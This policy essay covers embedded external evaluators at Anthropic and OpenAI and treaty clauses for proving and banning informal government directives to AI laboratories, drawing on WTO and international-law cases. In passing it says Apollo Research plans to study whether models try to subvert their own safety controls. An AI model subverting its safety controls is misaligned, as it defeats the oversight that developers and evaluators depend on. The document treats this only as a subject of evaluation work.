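### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would use this access to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, and to report incidents. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' authority whenever it likes. He also thinks that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei named as an example,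 has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies.

In October Anthropic began giving this access to a team from METR. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's six staff equipment and workspace, and kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR had less protection when it agreed to write Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked that review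 completely, although it made no redactions.

In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about them, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in her reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A rival government would be unlikely to get more access than the committee did.

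The assessment still shows how an evaluator can measure an outcome. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. If a laboratory promised to slow its research, repeated measurements like this could show whether it had, but they would probably miss a pause in one narrow field.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plan to send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. OpenAI can refuse any request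 for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but thinks they fall short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

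Access does little to help evaluators who have nothing specific to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments that would test developers' specific safety claims. If a developer published a canary about skipped safety tests, an evaluator could check it against staff interviews and internal messages.

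### Could an evaluator report a government request?

An evaluator with employee-like access might well learn of a government request that a company had passed on to its staff. A narrower or shorter assignment makes this less likely. Transluce's team will study alignment tests, not cryptography, and a six-week visit covers only about 12% of a year.

Evaluators would find it harder to tell the public about a government request, because the request is non-public information. Anthropic had the right to remove such information from METR's November assessment, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact it. If the request involved classified information, the evaluators might also break the law by revealing it.

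METR could still give readers a hint by disclosing that redactions had affected its conclusions, and Transluce could do so by reporting that OpenAI had refused access to a particular project. As with a warrant canary, readers would have difficulty interpreting the hint, because companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. Anthropic, for example, said it made its November redactions to avoid helping other AI developers.

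An evaluator could more safely report the effect of a request. A statement that a company had skipped a test required by its safety framework would not name any official and need not expose technical secrets. Even if the company could redact the report, it might struggle to justify removing such a statement, and a rival state could learn from it that the company had broken its pledge. The rival would still have to trust the evaluator, and in Anthropic's case Beijing would be relying on an American organisation that the company itself had invited.

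## Treaty terms for unwritten instructions

An outside evaluator might show that a company had skipped a test its government had promised, but the government could still say that the company had acted alone. Whether that defense succeeds depends on the treaty's wording and the law behind it. Trade law is the best place to start, because states have been complaining about each other's unwritten instructions there for decades.

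### How the WTO proves an unwritten measure

The leading case concerned zeroing, a US Department of Commerce practice that no published American rule required. To find out whether a foreign company is dumping, the department compares the company's export prices with its home prices, model by model. Suppose a company exports equal numbers of two models that each sell for $100 at home, one for $90 and the other for $110. On average it is not dumping. But the department counted the difference on the second model as zero instead of minus $10, which left $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, or 5%.

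In a 2006 case brought by the European Communities, the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, held that a state can challenge another state's unwritten rule. The complainant must prove the rule's exact content, that it is attributable to the other state, and that it has "general and prospective application", meaning that it covers a whole class of cases, including future ones. The Appellate Body called this a "high threshold".

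The Europeans met this standard mainly because of the department's software. Every program that calculated dumping contained the same lines of code, which left out the negative results, and the department's manual described the programs as standard. The United States could not name one case in which it had done the calculation differently. The judges said this was considerably more than "a string of cases, or repeat action". The finding covered only new investigations, because the judges lacked the facts to decide whether the same unwritten rule applied in the department's later reviews.

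Argentina's import requirements were much more like an informal directive. From at least 2009, officials made companies accept one or more of five conditions before they could import: export enough to offset the imports, import less, use more local parts, invest in Argentina, or keep profits in the country. No law set out these conditions. They appeared in private agreements and in letters from companies to officials. The WTO's *Argentina* lists among its exhibits news reports that Porsche would have to export wine to import cars, and that BMW was selling rice.

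The European Union, the United States and Japan complained, but could produce only a few of the letters. Companies had refused to release the rest because they feared that Argentina would block their imports. Argentina had copies but would not hand them over. The WTO panel proposed that an independent expert read the documents in confidence and answer its questions, so that neither the panel nor the other side would see them. The United States, Japan and Argentina objected, and the panel dropped the idea.

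The panel relied on some 900 exhibits, over 90% of them from the complainants. They included official announcements, surveys of importers and 17 transcripts of calls in which company executives discussed their results with investors. A Geneva notary certified having seen copies of four agreements and four letters, and two executives gave sworn statements without revealing their companies' names. Argentina argued that press articles had no value as evidence, although it had submitted some itself. The panel accepted that articles could help corroborate other evidence, especially when a measure was unwritten.

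On appeal in 2015, the WTO Appellate Body relaxed the three-part test. A complainant must always prove attribution and precise content, but needs to prove general and prospective application only if it claims the measure is a rule. The complainants had instead described Argentina's conduct as a decision that officials applied systematically and would continue to apply.

| What the complainants had to prove | Zeroing | Argentina's import conditions |
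|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The Commerce Department did the calculations | Argentina did not dispute it |
| Precise content | Lines of code that left out negative results | Five conditions that officials combined to suit each company |
| Application | General and prospective, since the code was in every program | Systematic and continuing, since it affected many industries and a senior official said the policy would go on |

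The United States has argued both sides of whether an unwritten measure requires extra proof. When it defended zeroing, it said that an unwritten measure required much more evidence than the panel had demanded. When it was suing Argentina, it denied in USTR's *Opening Statement at the Second Panel Meeting* (2013) that unwritten measures carried any special burden of proof. A government that negotiates an AI treaty should also expect to be the complainant in some disputes and the respondent in others.

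An AI complainant would probably have less evidence than either of these. Argentina's president and ministers announced their policy of "managed trade" in speeches, and the complainants only had to connect companies' experiences to that policy. A government that privately asks a laboratory to break a pledge has no reason to announce the request. It may also ask only once. The 2015 ruling would not prevent a complaint about a single act, but the complainant could not use repetition to show what the instruction was.

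Proof does not guarantee compliance either. In *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Antidumping*, Hoekman and Wauters discuss 2009 rulings that the United States was still zeroing in its annual reviews. The Appellate Body had issued eight reports on the practice by the time of the case that Prusa and Vermulst describe in *United States*.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

WTO complainants usually challenge the actions of officials, but an AI dispute may concern the actions of a company, which international law does not normally attribute to the state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the exceptions in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), and three of them matter for AI.

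Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. If a state gives a railway company police powers, the state is responsible for how the company uses those powers but not for how it sells tickets. An AI company that had the legal power to license other companies' models might fall under this article, but an ordinary developer would not.

Article 8 covers a company that acts on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that broke the obligation. If an official tells a laboratory to release an untested model and the laboratory does so, the release counts as the state's act. A claimant would still have to prove what the official said. It is less clear whether a request counts as an instruction if the company could safely have refused it.

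Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, which requires more than praise. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders adopted the occupation by deciding to continue it. By contrast, the White House did not adopt OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 when it said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

The International Court of Justice has made control very hard to prove. In 1986 it held that abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, equipped and helped to direct in Nicaragua, were not American acts. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. A criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility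 in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007*, 2007).

By that standard, a government does not control a laboratory merely because it buys the laboratory's products, licenses its chips and could ruin it with an export order. Owning the laboratory would not be enough either.

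Treaty drafters can avoid much of this problem by regulating the request. An official who telephones a laboratory is part of the state, and the call is the state's act even if the official exceeded their authority or ignored orders. If the treaty forbids such requests, the complainant does not need to show that the government controlled the company, or even that the company obeyed.

### Duties to publish

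Some trade rules make it a breach for a government to keep its measures secret. Article X of GATT requires governments to publish promptly their trade laws, regulations and administrative rulings "of general application". It exempts confidential information whose disclosure would harm the public interest or particular companies. It also would not usually cover an instruction to a single company, because such an instruction is not general.

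China accepted a broader duty when it joined the WTO in 2001. In its accession protocol, it committed to enforce only those measures affecting trade that it has published and made readily available. Read literally, this forbids a customs office from stopping goods on the basis of an unpublished instruction.

A publication duty gives a complainant a second claim. The United States, for example, argued in USTR's *U.S. Second Written Submission* (2013) that Argentina's unwritten conditions also broke Article X. But a complainant must find the instruction before it can show that nobody published it. China's protocol did not stop the reported customs instructions on rare earths or Nvidia's chips.

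### The Phase One clause

The closest existing text to a ban on informal directives is in the Phase One trade agreement, which the United States and China signed in January 2020. American companies had complained that Chinese officials pressed them, often orally, to share technology with Chinese partners in return for permits. Under the agreement, neither government may "require or pressure, formally or informally", the other's companies to transfer technology as a condition of an approval, market access or some other advantage.

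No court or panel enforces this. Complaints rise through several levels of officials, and if they cannot agree, the complaining side may suspend an obligation or take another proportionate step. If the other side believes that step was taken in bad faith, its remedy is to withdraw from the whole agreement.

There is little public evidence that the clause changed officials' behaviour. The US Trade Representative concluded in 2024 that China had not eliminated many of the practices that led to the dispute, but this was one party's view and covered more than informal pressure. Company surveys would not show whether behaviour had changed, because a fall in complaints could mean that officials had stopped applying pressure or that companies had become more afraid to report it. The clause does show that both governments could accept a written ban on informal pressure. However, it protected foreign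 companies, whose own government wanted to hear their complaints, while an AI clause would mostly concern what a government says to its own companies.

### Results, requests and pressure

Drafters can avoid the question of whether a state gave instructions by making each state promise a result. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and an extra warhead would have been a breach whoever had ordered it. An AI treaty could likewise make each state answerable for every training run on its territory that exceeds a set limit. A government would then be liable for companies it may not control, so it would need domestic laws strong enough to restrain them. Governments may reasonably object that they cannot guarantee what every private company does.

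A weaker version would require each state to try to prevent breaches. In the genocide case, the Court did not attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but found that Serbia had failed in its separate duty to prevent them. Such a duty avoids the control test, but both sides can then argue about how hard a state should have tried. Neither version helps much with a pledge that has no measurable result, such as a promise to judge test results honestly.

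For those pledges, the treaty has to cover requests and pressure explicitly. The WTO's safeguards agreement, in force since 1995, bans the "voluntary" export restraints that governments used to negotiate with each other. It also forbids governments to encourage or support equivalent restraints by companies. The word "encourage" is useful because it covers a request with no threat behind it, which the GATT panel's 1988 test of incentives might miss.

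A broad definition would cover many harmless conversations. Officials and AI companies talk every day about security, hiring and electricity, and lawyers would advise both to say less. Such a definition could also discourage good requests, such as asking a company to delay a dangerous model. A ban should therefore cover only requests to do what the treaty forbids or to stop doing what it requires.

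### Confidential notice and protected reports

Most governments would reject a duty to publish every request, but they might agree to tell each other about requests in confidence. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. For AI, each government would need an office to collect requests from its agencies and send short descriptions to the other governments. This would be a burden, and leaks would be a constant risk.

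A duty to notify the other side of informal requests is useful even though a government that is cheating will not report itself. If an unreported request leaks, officials cannot say that the conversation was informal and broke no rule, because the missing notice is itself a breach. The other side can establish that breach by checking its own files. The duty also gives a government that has restrained its laboratories a way to tell the other side without announcing it publicly.

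Wasil and colleagues propose anonymous reporting channels, job protection and legal support for whistleblowers, and cooperation between countries to protect those who cross borders. Companies may need protection too, since in the Argentine case they had the best documents but were afraid to release them. A treaty could let a company deposit a record of a request with a neutral expert, as the panel proposed.

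An official channel for staff to report secrets to a foreign body looks like espionage to a security service. A domestic inspector could receive the reports instead and tell the treaty body only whether a breach had occurred, but a government might control its own inspector.

*Treaty-Following AI* instead suggests building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. If such agents did a government's work, an official could not quietly use them to breach it. The proposal focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, so it would not affect a call from an official to a company's chief executive.

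### When a state will not answer

WTO panels can ask a government for information, and may weigh a refusal alongside the other evidence. An AI treaty could give a reviewer the same power. How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a government has issued a forbidden instruction. If a guilty government would always refuse to answer and an innocent one would refuse half the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 18%. Governments refuse questions about security so often that a refusal alone should never establish a breach.

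After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Albania controlled the place where better evidence might be. But when Britain withheld its own naval orders, citing secrecy, the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask another member to explain a suspicious activity, which must answer within ten days. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in the other's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse, and the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under rules on "managed access", the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit which rooms inspectors enter.

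By the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, no state had used its right to demand an inspection of another state. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but states also had reason to fear that a demand would end in an embarrassing failure or prompt one in return. The US law implementing the convention allows the President to deny an inspection on national security grounds, which weakens the promise that no state can refuse one.

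Challenge inspections would also work less well for informal directives than for chemical weapons. A chemical weapons factory leaves equipment and residues for inspectors to find, but evidence of a spoken request would have to come from messages, diaries and interviews. Managed access lets the host state keep inspectors out of the computers where such records would be stored.

### The right to suspend

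If a breach is serious enough, the other side may want to stop keeping its own promises. General treaty law already allows a party to suspend a bilateral treaty after a material breach, and Phase One allows smaller, proportionate steps. Such a right lets the injured party respond without waiting years for a ruling.

In an AI treaty, however, suspension could do more damage than the original breach. A state that responds to a false alarm by releasing an untested model cannot undo the release. A treaty could therefore let states suspend benefits first, such as access to research or shared test results, and keep the safety limits in place until a reviewer had examined the evidence, although a state that believed its rival was racing ahead might not wait for the review.

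### The national-security objection

*Treaty-Following AI* describes a "security-transparency tradeoff", in which the monitoring that makes an agreement credible can also expose sensitive information. Governments would raise this objection to most of the terms above. Trade law already accepts a version of it, since GATT lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

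A rival seldom needs the sensitive part of an instruction. To learn whether a pledge still holds, it needs to know which pledge the instruction affected, when, and on whose authority, but not the technical details, which the US senators who questioned the June restrictions were also willing to keep classified. If even the existence of a request is sensitive, a government could deposit a sealed, dated record with a neutral body and open it later. The record would not reassure anyone at the time, but it would stop the government from inventing a convenient account afterwards.

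This reply is much weaker when the subject is narrow. If a code-breaking agency reports that it has restricted some research, a rival can guess why. A security exemption would then be justified, but a senior official should have to sign for each use, and the exemption should never cover an instruction to break the treaty. Otherwise officials could exempt the requests that the treaty was meant to stop.

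### A model clause

The following draft combines a ban, a duty to notify and a limited inference from silence:

1. No Party shall order, request or encourage any person, formally or informally, to do what this Agreement forbids or to stop doing what it requires.
2. Within 30 days of giving a developer any instruction or request, written or oral, that materially affects an activity covered by this Agreement, a Party shall notify the other Party in confidence. The notice shall state the date, the issuing body and the commitment affected. It need not include technical details.
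3. If a Party does not give a reasoned answer within ten days to a question about such an instruction or request, an agreed reviewer may consider that failure together with other evidence.

Suppose this clause were part of an agreement in which China and the United States promised to limit research on dangerous cyber capabilities and declare their stocks of AI chips.

**The cryptography request.** The request to pause research would not have broken paragraph 1, because a pause meant less of the work the agreement limited, but paragraph 2 would have required Washington to report it. If Anthropic paused in October, as Reuters' sources said, Beijing should have received a notice by the end of November, about when the first leak appeared. The notice would have given Beijing an official date and an issuing body instead of anonymous reports.

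The notice would not have shown that the laboratories obeyed, or explained the work that small teams reportedly continued to do with the NSA. The agreement might allow defensive work, but asking the teams to continue helping the agency break codes could violate paragraph 1. Beijing could not have told from a date and a name which kind of work the teams were doing. The name "National Security Agency" would also have suggested a link to encryption, so Washington would probably have claimed an exemption, and Beijing would again have had to rely on newspaper reports.

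China's instructions to avoid Nvidia's chips would not have violated paragraph 1 either, since it would only have required China to declare its chips, not to buy foreign ones. Whether paragraph 2 applied is debatable. Beijing could argue that purchases were a commercial matter, and Washington that they determined the stock China had to declare. A better draft would mention chip purchases explicitly, though Washington would then have to report its own private requests to chip buyers.

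If the clause did apply, it would have required a notice months before Nvidia's filings confirmed the restrictions. Officials reportedly told companies on 13 January 2026 to buy the H200 only when necessary, so the notice would have been due by 12 February. Paragraph 3 would have added little before the filings, because a reviewer would have had little except press reports to weigh alongside a refusal to answer.

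The United States could also have filed a WTO complaint, since GATT bans import restrictions whatever form they take. The reported customs instruction would be easy to attribute to the state, because customs officers work for it. As evidence, Nvidia's filings resemble the investor calls in the Argentine case. The precise content would be harder to prove, because the reported policy kept changing. The United States would also be complaining about barriers to a chip whose export it restricts.

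The contradictory reports of January suggest that customs, the industry ministry and the planning agency may each have been giving companies different advice, possibly without any single office knowing all of it. China would need its agencies to start sharing their informal directives with each other before it could reliably report them to Washington.
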